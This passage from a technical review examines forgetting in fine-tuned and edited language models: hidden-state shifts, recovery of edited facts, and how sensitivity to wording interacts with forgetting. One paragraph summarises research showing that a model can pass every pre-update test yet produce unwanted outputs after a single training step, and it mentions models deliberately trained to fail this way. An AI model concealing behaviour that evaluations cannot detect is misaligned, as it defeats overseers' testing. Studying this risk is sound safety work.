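The recovery depends on the normalisation before the output matrix. As the common shift grows, it takes up more of the fixed length that this step gives every hidden state, and leaves less for the part that identifies the individual fact. Write $s$ for the length of the shift, $\sigma$ for the length of the individual part and $d$ for the number of dimensions. If all new facts have the same $s$ and $\sigma$, the shift changes at the rate

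$$\frac{ds}{dt} = \alpha\sqrt{d}\;\frac{\sigma\,(\sigma\,\gamma_{sh} - s\,\gamma_{ind})}{(s^2+\sigma^2)^{3/2}}.$$

Here $\gamma_{sh}$ measures how much the shared direction favours the correct new answers over the model's current predictions, and $\gamma_{ind}$ measures the same for the individual parts. Everything outside the brackets is positive, so the terms inside them determine whether the shift grows or shrinks.

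Early in training, the individual parts of the new facts point confidently to wrong answers, and $\gamma_{ind}$ is negative. With $\sigma = 1$, $s = 2$, $\gamma_{sh} = 0.1$ and $\gamma_{ind} = -1$, the bracketed expression equals 2.1 and the shift grows, because shrinking the misleading individual parts reduces the error. Once the model has learned the new people individually, $\gamma_{ind}$ turns positive. With $\gamma_{ind} = 1$, the expression equals −1.9 and the shift shrinks. The old hidden states move back along with the new ones, so the old answers return. Without normalisation, the $\gamma_{ind}$ term disappears from the equation, and in simulations the collapse was permanent.

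The collapse comes first because the errors that all new facts share act on every hidden state with weight $\alpha$, while a fact's own error acts on its own hidden state with weight $1/n$. In the simulations, with $\alpha = 0.5$ and $n = 128$ new facts, the shared errors acted 64 times as strongly.

In the Transformer, subtracting the common change from the old facts' logits removed the collapse entirely. In the two-layer model, deleting only the part of the weight change that acts on $\mu$ raised recall at its lowest point from 17% to 100%. After about 1,000 steps, the same deletion raised recall from 55% to 91%.

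The missing 9% comes from drift specific to each fact. The specific parts of two keys still overlap slightly by chance, so each new fact pushes each old hidden state slightly. These pushes vary from one old fact to the next, and nothing in the equations counteracts them, so they accumulate as long as the new facts produce errors. When the model got a group A fact wrong, it gave the answer of the new fact with the most similar key twice as often as that of a randomly chosen new fact. Wu measured the total drift, which includes both kinds, so its size alone can't show how much is reversible.

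### One direction in a pretrained model

Palit and colleagues designed the small models' data to produce a common shift. To see whether such a shift also appears in a model trained on real text, they fine-tuned OLMo 2 1B, an open model with a billion parameters, and tracked 422 real facts.

The model recalled 87% of these facts at the start, and recall rose to about 93% in the first 30 steps. In 47 of the 54 cases that the model initially got wrong, it already ranked the right answer above the other possible answers, but some continuation that wasn't an answer scored higher. Training on documents that state facts made answers in general more likely, which corrected many of these cases. Some of the model's knowledge was thus hidden before any update.

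Recall of the old facts then collapsed. In one run, the new facts were about invented people, whose names gave no clue to their employers or home cities. Recall fell to 28%, then recovered to 38% by step 400 as the model learned the new facts. In another run, the new facts were about real products and their manufacturers, and recall never recovered. Palit and colleagues suggest that this is because a product's type is a clue to its manufacturer's type, so the shared direction keeps helping the model pick the right answer and training never removes the shift. If they are right, the regularities that help a model learn new facts quickly also keep the old ones hidden.

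They then tried to remove the shift from the weights. For each of 112 weight matrices, they took the total change since the start of fine-tuning, split it into separate directions and subtracted the strongest, which typically accounted for about 15% of the change's squared size. Subtracting a random change of the same size had no effect on recall.

| New facts | Step | Old facts, as trained | Old facts, direction removed | New facts, as trained | New facts, direction removed |
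|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented people | 80 | 28% | 77% | 3% | 1% |
| Invented people | 400 | 38% | 70% | 90% | 40% |
| Real products | 80 | 73% | 88% | 46% | 25% |
| Real products | 400 | 55% | 79% | 100% | 66% |

The correction also removes some of the new facts, so it might only be returning the model to an earlier point in training. To check this in the run on real products, Palit and colleagues compared each corrected model with the trained model at the step where it had first learned as many new facts as the corrected model retained.

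| Accuracy on new facts | Old facts, direction removed | Old facts, ordinary training |
|---|---|---|
| 21% | 88% | 81% |
| 34% | 88% | 73% |
| 66% | 79% | 72% |

The corrected model recalled more old facts each time, so part of the forgetting in ordinary training was a loss of access that one change per matrix could undo. In the last row, recall of old facts was still 8 points below its starting value after the correction, which had also made the model lose a third of the new facts. The result comes from one small model, and the two kinds of new facts differ in other ways besides how much a name reveals.

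### Twenty facts in a row

O'Neill and colleagues taught Qwen3-4B twenty invented facts one at a time, training a new LoRA adapter for each fact and merging it into the model before starting the next. One fact was that "Zorvathine" is a metal that melts when cooled below −10 °C. They trained some models on the same statement of each fact, repeated in two fixed formats. They trained others on 24 varied examples of each fact, including rewordings, questions with answers, practical consequences and contrasts with common knowledge.

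None of the test questions appeared in training. Some asked for the fact directly, while others required the model to use it, for example by asking whether a Zorvathine vessel would stay solid while holding liquid nitrogen. Strict marking accepted only the right conclusion (it would melt), while lenient marking also accepted an answer that only restated the fact. When the model was trained on a single fact, repeated statements taught it to recite the fact without being able to use it well. Lenient scores were 26 to 28 points higher than strict ones after training on repeated statements, but only 3 to 4 points higher after training on varied examples.

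After training the model on the twentieth fact, O'Neill and colleagues tested it on the first nineteen. Under strict marking, it answered 1% of the questions correctly if it had trained on repeated statements and 46% if it had trained on varied examples. On a second set of invented facts, the scores were 3% and 37%. They also tried distillation, which trains the model to match the predictions of a copy that has the fact in its prompt. With the same varied prompts, accuracy on the earlier facts was between 13% and 31%.

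The varied examples could have helped by storing each fact more firmly or by doing less damage to the facts already there. To separate these explanations, O'Neill and colleagues wrote one fact in either style, then ten more in either style, and measured strict accuracy on the first fact at the end. They repeated this for 24 first facts and three random seeds.

| How the first fact was taught | Ten later facts: repeated statements | Ten later facts: varied examples |
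|---|---|---|
| Repeated statements | 9.0% | 47.8% |
| Varied examples | 7.8% | 44.2% |

Varying the later facts raised retention of the first fact by 37.6 points on average, while varying the first fact made no clear difference (−2.4 points, 95% interval −9.2 to 4.1). By contrast, the edited facts in Llama 3 8B survived later fine-tuning better when the edit included paraphrases. This may be because the later training there used general instructions, not more new facts.

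The damage probably did not come from successive adapters using the same directions. A penalty that pushed the adapters apart cut their overlap by more than half, but strict accuracy on questions that required using the facts was about the same with the penalty (46.7%) as without it (44.4%). The overlap was already very small without the penalty, so reducing it further had little room to help.

### What survives in the facts that failed

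O'Neill and colleagues also tested whether facts the model could no longer answer questions about had left a trace. They measured how much the log-probability of a plain statement of each fact rose when the model learned it, and how much of that gain remained later. With repeated statements, the model failed every question about a fact after the twentieth update in 54 cases. In the median case, 69% of the gain remained.

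That is evidence of a trace, but a log scale makes the trace look stronger than it is. Suppose that learning a fact raises the log-probability of its statement from −40 to −10. If 69% of the gain remains, the log-probability is −19.3, and the statement is about 11,000 times less probable than it was just after training. Part of the gain may also come from learning the spelling of an invented name or the style of the statements, which the model could retain while losing the fact.

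In the main text, O'Neill and colleagues describe 68.8% of the wrong answers as giving the newest fact. In an appendix, they give the counts (225 of 327) and describe these answers as containing content from any fact written later in the sequence. The appendix's description is safer because it comes with the counts and a later fact need not be the newest. The 68.8% is unrelated to the 69% of the log-probability gain. The drift towards later facts resembles the common shift, which also favours the new answers, but O'Neill and colleagues did not look for such a shift in the hidden states.

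They point out several weaknesses in their evidence, including that they did not control the size of the updates. Training for 24 steps on one repeated sentence changed the weights more than 24 steps on varied examples. Larger changes usually cause more forgetting, so the gap between 1% and 46% may be partly due to the size of the updates rather than the variety of the examples.

The updates also damaged the models' general abilities. After models were taught twenty facts with varied examples, their average accuracy on a small set of maths, knowledge and format-following questions fell from 81.0% to 62.3%. Their accuracy on questions that required using an unfamiliar fact given in the prompt fell from 83.3% to 73.9%. They could still use most facts they were given, which suggests that the damage was too mild to explain a near-total failure. But these figures come from models trained on varied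 examples, and nearly all the facts that failed completely came from models trained on repeated statements.

Finally, O'Neill and colleagues did not show that the forgotten facts can be recovered. In 2024, Vaidehi Patil and colleagues recovered supposedly deleted facts from a model's hidden states and by rephrasing questions. O'Neill and colleagues did not try this with their forgotten facts. They base their claim that the model lost access to the facts, rather than the facts themselves, on the log-probability of one statement per fact.

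### Undoing an edit without knowing the old fact

Research on knowledge editing gives stronger evidence that old facts can be recovered. Holmov, Youssef and colleagues (2026), in *One Mask to Rule Them All*, tried to undo edits made with ROME and MEMIT by setting some of the edited weights to zero. They used 3,000 edits to train a mask that marks which weights to keep and which to set to zero. The training favoured masks that made the old answer more probable than the new one, removed few weights and kept the model's predictions close to those of the unedited model.

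They used the same mask for every edit and then tested it on edits to other facts. In GPT-2 XL, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen2.5 7B, the mask deleted between 4.5% and 15.3% of the weights in one matrix. With the mask applied, the old answer was more probable than the new one in 68% to 82% of the unseen edits, compared with 0% to 7% without it. The mask can only delete weights, and it was made without using these facts, so the old answers must have come from the remaining weights.

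Holmov and colleagues think that an edit succeeds by producing a signal for the new answer strong enough to override the old one. In GPT-2 XL, a ROME edit made the edited layer contribute 35 times as much as usual to the new answer's score. The attention parts of later layers then passed this signal on, while the later feed-forward parts behaved much as they did for unedited facts. The mask removed the excess signal. When the researchers kept it in place while making new ROME edits, the success rate fell from 98% to 38%.

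The mask sometimes also affected general ability. Unedited GPT-2 XL had a perplexity (a measure of error in predicting ordinary text) of 17.8. A ROME edit raised it to 44.5, and the mask brought it down to 25.7. In Llama 3.2 with MEMIT, perplexity rose from 9.5 to 10.8 with the edits and to 12.5 with the mask.

A model can also return to preferring the old answer without recovering the fact. The unedited Llama 3.2 gave the old answers an average probability of only about 0.002%, so its test mostly compares two answers the model was very unlikely to give. In GPT-2 XL the average was 4.5%. The results are specific to editors that write a strong signal into one or a few layers, and may not carry over to ordinary fine-tuning.

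### Recognising a fact but failing to state it

A model may fail to state a fact yet recognise it when someone else states it. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, tested this in four families of open models at two sizes each. They taught the models invented facts, such as the name of a cure for an invented disease, through paraphrased statements. They asked the models either to name the cure or to judge whether a proposed cure was right. The score for judging averaged accuracy on right and wrong proposals, so a model that always agreed would get 50%.

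When training continued on unrelated facts, the models' ability to name the answer collapsed quickly. Their ability to judge a proposed answer declined more slowly and levelled off higher, especially in larger models and those trained longer on the original facts. Testing only whether models could name the answer would therefore have overstated how much they had forgotten.

The result doesn't show that the facts were intact, though. To name a cure, a model has to rank the right name above everything else it could write, while to judge a proposal it only has to choose between yes and no. A weakened memory of the fact could be enough to judge a proposal but not to name the cure. The models could judge proposals before they could name answers, which supports this reading. Davidson and colleagues may have measured the same process in reverse during continued training, with each fact partly erased.

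Their experiment on updated facts supports more directly the view that old facts survive. They replaced the answer in every training sentence about a fact and trained the models further. The models then named only the new answer, but when asked to judge answers, they accepted both the old and the new one. The training data never stated that the old answer was wrong, so the models were not trained to reject it.

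GPT-5.4 showed a similar gap on real facts. When asked directly for the scores of basketball games from around 2013, it was right about half the time. When given a score to judge, it accepted correct ones 80% of the time and rejected wrong ones 88% of the time. This is evidence that the form of the question matters, but it doesn't show that later training hid the facts, since the model may never have learned these scores well.

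### The slow decline

Lost access can't explain all forgetting. If an update shifts the hidden states for all the old facts in the same way, one correction can restore many of them. But if it shifts each fact's hidden state differently, undoing the change requires information about that particular fact. If nobody has kept a record of the fact, it is lost for practical purposes, even if some trace of it remains in the weights.

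Palit and colleagues tested whether preventing the collapse also prevents the slow decline. In their two-layer model, removing the shared part of the weight change at every training step eliminated the collapse, and the model still learned the new facts. But after 5,000 steps it recalled 45% of the old facts, compared with 51% after ordinary training. Adding 16 of the 128 old facts to every training batch reduced the collapse more than the slow decline. At the lowest point, the model recalled 50% of the old facts left out of training, compared with 17% without the added facts. At the end, it recalled 62%, compared with 54%.

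The facts of group B, whose answers came from the same half as the new ones, did not go through the collapse, but they still declined steadily, and removing the common shift barely helped them. This kind of similarity between old and new data may be common outside the laboratory, since a company that updates a model on its own products will often reuse the same kinds of answer.

It is unclear how much of the slow decline is permanent. In the experiment by Zheng and colleagues, retraining on half of the old questions brought back 96% of the rest, even after 62,500 steps on new data. Palit and colleagues never retrained their models on old facts after the decline had set in, so some of the knowledge they count as eroded might also be recoverable.

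## Whether sensitivity to wording and forgetting make each other worse

When an update reduces an old answer's margin, a rewording that used to be harmless can change the answer, even if the update left the model exactly as sensitive to wording as before. Finding both forgetting and sensitivity to wording in one model therefore doesn't show that either makes the other worse.

### Adding up and interacting

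With $x'$ again for the reworded prompt and $W'$ for the updated weights, the change from the old weights and original wording to the new weights and new wording has three parts:

$$h(x',W') - h(x,W) = \text{drift} + \text{displacement} + \text{interaction}.$$

The interaction is what drift and displacement leave unexplained:

$$\text{interaction} = [h(x',W') - h(x,W')] - [h(x',W) - h(x,W)].$$

The left bracket is the displacement in the updated model and the right bracket is the displacement in the old one, so the interaction is the change in displacement that the update causes. Rearranging the four terms gives the drift on the reworded prompt minus the drift on the original. So an update that makes rewording more harmful also does more harm to reworded prompts than to the originals. If the output matrix stays fixed, multiplying each part by $u_y - u_c$ gives its contribution to the margin.

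| | Addition, small margin | Addition, larger margin | Larger margin with interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting margin | 2.0 | 2.6 | 2.6 |
| Effect of the rewording | −1.2 | −1.2 | −1.2 |
| Effect of the update | −1.1 | −1.1 | −1.1 |
| Interaction | 0 | 0 | −0.5 |
| Margin after both | −0.3 | 0.3 | −0.2 |

In the first column, as in the earlier example with "Charles" and "Alfred", neither change alone flips the answer, but the two together do. The rewording still lowers the margin by 1.2 after the update, so the two effects simply add. With a margin of 2.6, their sum is too small to flip the answer. The answer flips only if the rewording lowers the margin by 1.7 in the updated model instead of 1.2, and only in that case has the update made the model more sensitive to wording.

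The accuracy gap between original and reworded questions doesn't show whether rewording and updating make each other worse. Suppose rewording always lowers a question's margin by 1.2 and an update always lowers it by 1.1, with no interaction. If every question starts with a margin of 2.0, the gap grows from 0 to 100 points after the update. If every question starts at 1.0, the gap shrinks from 100 points to 0, because the update alone makes every answer wrong. If the margins are spread evenly from 0 to 10, the gap is 12 points both before and after the update.

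Small margins can also make the two problems look causally linked. Either change alone flips the model's answer on a fact with a margin of 0.8, while both together leave the answer unchanged on a fact with a margin of 3.0. Across many facts, the ones the model gets wrong after rewording would also tend to be the ones it forgets after later updates, even though neither problem causes the other.

### Where an interaction could come from

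In a single layer that multiplies its input $k$ by a weight matrix, the interaction has a simple form. If the update adds $\Delta W$ to the matrix and the rewording changes the input to $\tilde k$, the four terms reduce to

$$\Delta W(\tilde k - k).$$

The interaction is zero unless the update responds to the direction in which the rewording moved the input. The interaction is a product of the two changes, so it is also small when both are small. But Wu's LoRA updates moved some hidden states by nearly the length of the states themselves, so the changes may not be small.

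The length of this product is the activation deviation that Liu and colleagues compared with the tolerance radius in their study of several edits to one subject. Their measurements are therefore evidence of an interaction at the edited layer, but only for the fact just edited and not for older knowledge. EngramEdit reduces the same problem by writing a fact to table rows that the model looks up for several wordings of that fact. In a deep network, an interaction can also arise in layers that the update did not change, if drift moves a hidden state to a region where those layers have a higher gain.

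An update that moved every hidden state by the same vector would produce no interaction, because the original and reworded prompts would move together. The common shift that Palit and colleagues found comes close to this for prompts with the same sentence pattern. But the size of the shift depends on how much a prompt overlaps with the new training data, so the hidden states for a question phrased very differently should drift less. The interaction would then be positive, and rewording would help. This would fit the finding that unusual prompts can restore abilities that seemed lost.

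Some drift is less uniform. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) measured how far the hidden states of entities absent from the new training data had turned. The average cosine distance was about 11% after ordinary fine-tuning and about 5% with self-distillation, in which a model learns partly from its own predictions. The states' neighbours also changed, so the states hadn't all moved together. Sensitivity to wording and forgetting could therefore interact, but the paper compared different entities, not different wordings of one question.

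### Sensitivity before and after one update

In *When Does Supervised Fine-Tuning Reduce Instruction Sensitivity?*, Jaekeol Choi tested the same models before and after using LoRA to train them to judge whether a passage answers a search query. Each training run used one fixed instruction. In each test, the models ranked passages under ten paraphrased instructions that were not in the training data. He measured sensitivity as the standard deviation of the ranking score, which runs from 0 to 1, across the ten instructions. The figures after training are averages over three runs.

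| Model | Before | After, short training instruction | After, detailed training instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 0.0905 | 0.0265 | 0.0299 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.0332 | 0.0143 | 0.0152 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.0126 | 0.0086 | 0.0189 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.0086 | 0.0059 | 0.0083 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.0174 | 0.0165 | 0.0155 |

The update reliably reduced sensitivity in the two smallest models. In Qwen3 8B, the change in sensitivity was not distinguishable from zero under either of the two training instructions, but the difference between the two changes was, and it had the same sign in all three runs. A third instruction gave nearly the same result as the detailed one. Three instructions are too few to show which property of an instruction matters, but the result suggests that the wording used in an update can affect how sensitive the model becomes.

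Choi tested only the task that the update taught, not older knowledge. An update could make a model steadier on its new task and more fragile on everything else. The standard deviation of ten overall scores also misses changes in the results for individual queries that cancel out.

The change in sensitivity also depended on the scoring method. On a product-search task, when Qwen3 8B wrote out its label, its sensitivity rose from 0.0121 to 0.0141 under one training instruction and 0.0171 under another. When Choi instead compared the probabilities of the two possible labels, sensitivity fell from 0.0136 to 0.0119 under the first instruction and rose slightly to 0.0138 under the second. The model wrote a valid label 99.8% of the time, so formatting errors don't explain the difference.

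In other cases, the answer format does explain an apparent interaction. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (2025) tested models after further training on text from one field. The models seemed to have forgotten a great deal when the prompt used a chat format, but much less when it contained worked examples. The paper attributes this largely to the models answering the chat prompts with code, which could keep the scorer from finding the answer.

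Broader instruction tuning, which trains a model on many kinds of request, has mixed effects on sensitivity. *On the Effect of Instruction Tuning Loss on Generalization* (2025) measured sensitivity to misspellings, rewordings and format changes, and found that tuned models were often more sensitive than their base models. Llama 3 8B was more sensitive after tuning on every dataset. Giving the response less weight in training reduced the sensitivity. The review in *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) concludes that standard instruction tuning raises average performance but leaves sensitivity mostly unchanged. Qin and colleagues, however, found that tuned models were less sensitive.

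Changing the weights does not in itself seem to make a model more sensitive. Quantization stores weights with fewer digits to save memory, which alters them without teaching the model anything. *Reliability Scaling Laws for Quantized Large Language Models* (2026) compared Llama 3 8B with five 4-bit versions on prompts with typos, emojis, slang and extra words, and the quantized versions did about as well as the original. Unlike rounding, though, training on new facts can be expected to favour particular wrong answers.

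### Paraphrases tested as updates accumulate

Few studies test paraphrases repeatedly through a series of updates, and those that do mostly report accuracy, not margins. When Liu and colleagues made 10,000 successive edits to Qwen3-8B, the accuracy gap between original and paraphrased prompts barely changed. At the intermediate checkpoints, it stayed between 42.3 and 44.5 points on CounterFact and between 5.5 and 6.9 on ZsRE. We would expect a steady gap if the effects of rewording and forgetting add together and the margins are spread evenly. Proportionally, though, accuracy fell slightly faster on paraphrases, losing 10% of its starting value between 1,000 and 10,000 CounterFact edits, compared with 8% on the original prompts. The experiment is also a weak test of how ordinary updates accumulate, because its update is batch-equivalent.

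*Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports up to 100 successive ROME edits to a diffusion language model, which fills in the tokens of a text over several passes instead of writing from left to right.

Raghavan, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Does Continual Imitation Learning Remain Grounded?*, ran a similar test on simulated robots that learned ten tasks in sequence from demonstrations. After each task, they tested the robots on all the tasks learned so far, using both the original instructions and paraphrases. They compared eight learning methods, including experience replay (ER), which keeps retraining on stored demonstrations, and PackNet, which reserves some weights for each task.

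The table shows how many percentage points lower the diffusion model and two of the robot methods scored with paraphrases.

| Test | Earlier gap | Final gap |
|---|---|---|
| Diffusion model, standard edits | 30 (10 edits) | 15 (100 edits) |
| Diffusion model, edits covering more keys | 20 (10 edits) | 10 (100 edits) |
| Robot, ER | 6.7 (average of all stages) | 19.4 (last stage) |
| Robot, PackNet | 6.4 (average of all stages) | 1.2 (last stage) |

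The diffusion model's gap shrank, mainly because paraphrase scores rose again after a low point at ten edits. With so few edits, a few facts can change the score by 10 points, so the recovery may be mostly noise.

ER gives the strongest sign that sensitivity to wording can grow. Its success rate with the original instructions averaged 58.5% over all stages and was 59.2% at the end, so it had not declined. With paraphrases it ended at about 40%. DMPEL, IsCiL and TAIL, three methods that add small trainable modules, also had larger gaps between original and paraphrased instructions at the end than on average. Sensitivity and forgetting could be making each other worse, but their effects could also simply add up, since updates can bring an action closer to failing while it still succeeds under the original instruction. PackNet's gap shrank, which is harder to explain because the method protects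 the weights it assigned to earlier tasks.

### Good retention with poor paraphrases

DMPEL shows that a method can be sensitive to wording without measurable forgetting. It adds a small module for each new task and learns how to combine the modules. Raghavan and colleagues measured its forgetting as 0.00, but its average success rate was 78.51% with the original instructions and 71.24% with paraphrases. (Their results table has 78.33% and 70.28%, which gives a similar gap.) All the training used the original instructions, so the gap may have been there from the start rather than resulting from later updates.

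The robots' success with paraphrases is also uncertain evidence that they understood the instructions, because a robot that partly ignores its instructions will look robust to paraphrases. When an instruction asked for a different goal, DMPEL completed the new goal and not the original one in only 22% of runs, and it still completed the original goal in 45%. These systems are small robot controllers with a separate language encoder, so the sizes of the gaps may not carry over to language models.

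Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ForgetBench*, found a wider gap in language models between retaining earlier facts and answering paraphrased questions. They made 500 edits one at a time and retested the earlier edits after every ten. The table shows how well models edited with AlphaEdit retained isolated facts, such as a person's age, and how much lower their accuracy was on paraphrased questions.

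| Model | Earlier facts retained | Loss on paraphrases |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 28% | 5 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 73% | 16 points |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 89% | 56 points |
| DeepSeek-R1 7B | 98% | 93 points |

The models that remembered best under the original wording lost most under paraphrases. This is partly because a model that recalls 28% of its facts can't lose more than 28 points. DeepSeek-R1 was also damaged in other ways, as only 62% of the tokens it generated counted as valid words. On multiple-choice questions about relations between simulated users, it lost 33 points on paraphrases, though lucky guesses narrow the gap in such a test. Gu and colleagues report one gap for the whole series of edits, so we can't tell from their results whether it grew.

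### Whether knowledge tied to one wording fades faster

The reverse effect would be that a model more easily forgets facts it knows under only one wording. *Fine Until Fine-Tuned Further* (2026) cites a 2024 study by Hoyeon Chang and colleagues in which models tended to forget facts seen in identical text faster than facts seen in paraphrases. The paper itself reports that repeated solutions make a maths adapter fragile under later training. Much of the lost ability returned after brief training on chat responses that weren't about maths, so some of it was still there but inaccessible.

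O'Neill and colleagues compared 15 combinations of data, training method and type of update. In combinations where the model could recite a fact but not use it after one update, it also tended to retain less after twenty (a rank correlation of −0.68, with a 95% interval of −0.88 to −0.29). But each combination used the same style of training for the first update and the later ones. When they tested the effects of the first and later training separately, teaching the first fact with varied examples didn't protect it. This is evidence against the idea that a narrowly learned fact is easier to lose, at least over ten later facts.

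### One measure for changes to inputs and weights

Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Breach in the Shield*, apply a single measure of influence to small changes in either the input or the weights. Let $g$ be the gradient of the error on the model's predicted answer with respect to the numbers being changed. Let $G$ be the Fisher information matrix, which measures how far such a change moves the model's output probabilities as a whole. The measure is

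$$FI = g^\top G^{-1} g.$$

The measure is large when a change can affect the predicted answer a lot without moving the whole distribution far. Multiplying the changed numbers by a constant alters the gradient but not the measure, which makes comparisons between inputs and weights more meaningful.

Dai and colleagues set some of Qwen2's weights to zero and tested it on four-option geography questions. Zeroing the most influential 1% brought accuracy below the 25% expected from guessing, while zeroing a random 5% made little difference. On one image question, masking the ten most influential patches lowered the probability of the correct answer from 0.72 to 0.43.

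They tested inputs and weights separately, so the experiments don't show whether the two kinds of fragility reinforce each other. The measure also uses only slopes at the current input and weights. For an input change $\delta$ and a weight change $\Delta$, a second-order expansion of the margin contains the term

$$\delta^\top M \Delta,$$

where $M$ holds the mixed second derivatives. This is the leading part of the interaction, and a measure built from first derivatives leaves it out. Computing the influence of the input before and after an update would at least show whether input sensitivity had changed.

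### What tests before an update can't guarantee

A model could also pass every wording test and still be easy to disrupt with an update. Suppose a toy model multiplies its input by two weights. One version has weights 1 and 1, and another has 10 and 0.1. Both return the input unchanged, so their outputs always match. A training step changes each weight in proportion to the other. If a step subtracts 0.01 times the other weight from each, the first version's weights become 0.99 and 0.99, with a product of about 0.98. The second version's weights become 9.999 and 0, so its output drops to zero.

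*Hair-Trigger Alignment* (Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues, 2026) extends this idea to a general proof about alignment, defined as avoiding a given set of unwanted outputs. Under mild conditions, for any such set and any update data, there is a model that avoids all the unwanted outputs before the update but produces one after a single training step on that data. Before the update, tests that look only at inputs and outputs cannot distinguish this model from one that the update wouldn't affect. The amount of unwanted behavior that can go undetected in a model this way can grow in proportion to its number of hidden parameters.

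Margins under different wordings are also outputs, so measuring them before an update cannot guarantee that an answer will survive it. However, the proof shows only that such failures are possible. Bakman and colleagues also produced language models that fail this way in tests of privacy, safety and honesty, but they trained the models specifically to do so. In ordinary models, margins may still predict retention well on average.

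### An experiment that could decide it

No experiment has yet tested the same previously learned facts in several wordings at many points during a series of updates. O'Neill and colleagues came closest, but they followed only one statement per fact, through twenty updates of differing size. A decisive experiment would use perhaps ten wordings of each question, including paraphrases, format changes and typos, none of which appear in the updates.

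At each checkpoint, the researchers would record the margin for every wording and calculate

$$I = [m(x',W') - m(x,W')] - [m(x',W) - m(x,W)].$$

The margin $m$ has to be measured against the same rival each time. Suppose "Alfred" and "Thomas" both trail "Charles" by 2.0, a rewording raises "Alfred" by 1.2, and an update raises "Thomas" by 1.1. After both changes, "Charles" still leads by 0.8, because the changes raise different rivals. If $m$ were measured against the strongest rival at each step, it would fall by 1.2 after the rewording alone, by 1.1 after the update alone, and by only 1.2 after both, which would look like an interaction that protects the answer.

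Checkpoints should be close together early in each update, or they could miss a temporary collapse like the one that Palit and colleagues found.

The interaction is noisier than a simple before-and-after comparison because it combines four measurements. If each has an independent error of $\sigma$, the interaction has an error of $2\sigma$. With 1,000 questions and an accuracy near 50%, each score has a standard error of 1.6 points and the interaction has one of 3.2. With 100 questions, the interaction's standard error is 10 points. Testing the same questions every time should reduce these errors, and margins carry more information than right-or-wrong scores. Repeating identical runs would measure the remaining noise, and repeating the training with several seeds would show how much the drift varies.

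The updates being compared should cause the same average drift on the original prompts. Otherwise, a style of training that changes the weights more will seem to make the model more sensitive. A random change to the weights that causes the same drift would serve as a control. If it increases the performance lost to rewording as much as real training does, the content of the new facts isn't responsible for the increase.

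If the two effects only add up, each rewording will reduce the margin by about the same amount at every checkpoint, and the sum of the losses from rewording and from updates will predict which answers flip. If updates make the model more sensitive to wording, the loss from rewording will grow as updates accumulate. To test whether sensitivity to wording makes forgetting worse, researchers would take facts with equal starting margins and compare how much later updates damage those that lose a lot of margin under rewording and those that lose little.
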